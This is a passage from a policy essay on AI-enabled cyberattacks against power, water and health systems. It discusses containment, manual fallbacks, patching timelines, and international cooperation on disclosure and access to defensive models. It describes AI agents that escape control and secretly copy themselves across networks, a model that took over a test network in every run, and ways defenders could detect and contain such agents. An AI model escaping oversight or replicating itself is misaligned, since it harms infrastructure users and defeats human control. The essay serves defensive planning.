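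The finding may not hold for long either. It describes attacks with cheap models, which are well behind the best closed models, such as the one that took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every run. In December the NCSC published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If downloadable models reach the level of today's best closed models within a year, basic precautions will stop a smaller share of attacks than they did this autumn.

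### Containment and working by hand

Dubber and Lazar, who are concerned with military agents that escape control and copy themselves, recommend several defences that still work when patching fails.

To contain an adaptive AI agent, operators of power and water systems would train monitoring software to recognise unusual behaviour in their own networks, because the agent won't match any known malicious file. Decoy computers could lure it into an isolated network where defenders could study it. Defenders could also feed it corrupted data to make it behave erratically. Telecommunications and cloud companies would look for signs that the agent was slowly copying itself across many networks, which a single victim couldn't notice. Most of these methods still need research, and nobody has tried them on a real agent of this kind.

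The proposals for resilience are older and more dependable. Operators would divide their networks so that an agent that got into a water-treatment controller couldn't move on to the power supply. Staff would be able to take over pumps and switches by hand. Utilities would also keep paper copies of critical records, along with manual signalling and recovery procedures that work without a network. Dubber and Lazar admit that most of this is standard advice, which operators have neglected because of cost, complexity or too much faith in their outer defences.

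Manual control is also the best answer to the objection that some industrial systems can't be patched. A controller in a water plant may run for decades, its maker may no longer supply updates, and installing one could mean shutting off the water. For such systems the August letter recommends "compensating controls", meaning other protections around the weak machine. The plant could, for example, disconnect the controller from the internet and put a gateway in front of it that accepts only a few commands. The gateway may also have flaws, but an AI agent can't exploit a valve that a worker turns by hand. Manual control is expensive, because the plant has to keep enough trained people on duty to operate it. A small utility probably can't afford this without public money.

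### Poor countries, the transition and hostile states

Poor countries have less money and fewer specialists for cyber defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* reports that Glasswing's June expansion brought in organisations from power, water and healthcare, but most of the world's countries remained outside it. Dubber and Lazar argue that gaps in monitoring, especially in the developing world, could let even a noisy agent go unnoticed. Rich countries have a selfish reason to care, because a hijacked server in a poorly defended country can be used to attack a hospital anywhere.

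Timing is another difficulty, because the National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. Writing an exploit or a fraudulent email is easy to automate from start to finish, whereas defenders have to coordinate teams, test changes and keep services running. In the longer term defenders might gain a lasting advantage, because they can see their entire networks and could have AI check and repair them continuously. The National Academies do not say when this would happen. Paul England, who co-wrote the consultation, says the main task is to shorten the time between the two periods (Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). His co-author Nadya Bliss warns that security will continue to get less attention than new capabilities unless the incentives change.

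The case for defence alone has a serious gap. Someone who believes that defenders will win eventually, but that the next few years are dangerous, has good reason to want attackers' tools to spread more slowly in the meantime. The National Academies acknowledge that access limits may buy time.

Defence also does not restrain a government that is determined to attack. According to the summary of NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but very likely to increase their speed and scale. Better security makes each operation more expensive, which would deter many criminals, but an intelligence service with a large budget can keep trying, bribe an employee or use a flaw that nobody else has found. Defence also does nothing about the risk that one nuclear power finds another's agent in its command system and assumes an attack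 is coming. A promise to stay out of such systems deals with the cause of that risk, while manual backups might reduce the damage from an intrusion.

### What defenders need from other countries

Most of the defence agenda does not require the agreement of foreign governments. A hospital, for example, can patch its computers on its own. A few parts do depend on other countries, and the August letter itself calls for international coordination.

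Security researchers already report software flaws across borders without a treaty. Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 open-source projects under its own policy, and the 90-day disclosure deadline is a software industry custom. An agreement could also get governments to report the flaws they find and keep for their own operations, as the NSA kept the one later used in WannaCry. Nobody could verify that governments were keeping such a promise, but AI may be making secrecy less worthwhile. Entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. If other people find the same flaws within months, a government that keeps one secret gets less use from it, and its own hospitals are exposed until the flaw is fixed.

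Allies can easily share warnings, and they need no new treaty to share more. Sharing is harder when an attack passes through a rival's territory. Shutting down a hijacked server or an illegal reseller of model access usually requires help from local police. So does much of what the August signatories meant when they asked governments to "impose costs on attackers", at least if those costs include arrests. UN norms already ask states to respond to requests for help, and the US-China incident channel could carry some of those requests.

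Access for foreign defenders depends mainly on the United States. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it intends to keep adding organisations overseas, but the American export order of June 2026 cut off foreign defenders overnight. A formal agreement to exempt vetted defenders from future orders would be more dependable than a company's stated intention.

Defenders also need time, which they can't get by themselves. If owners patch half of their remaining vulnerable machines every 90 days, they need about 300 days (ten months) to patch nine in ten. AISI found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months. Owners could get ahead by patching three times as fast, which would take about 100 days. Otherwise somebody has to hold back the strongest open-weight models for longer, which would require both China and the United States to agree.
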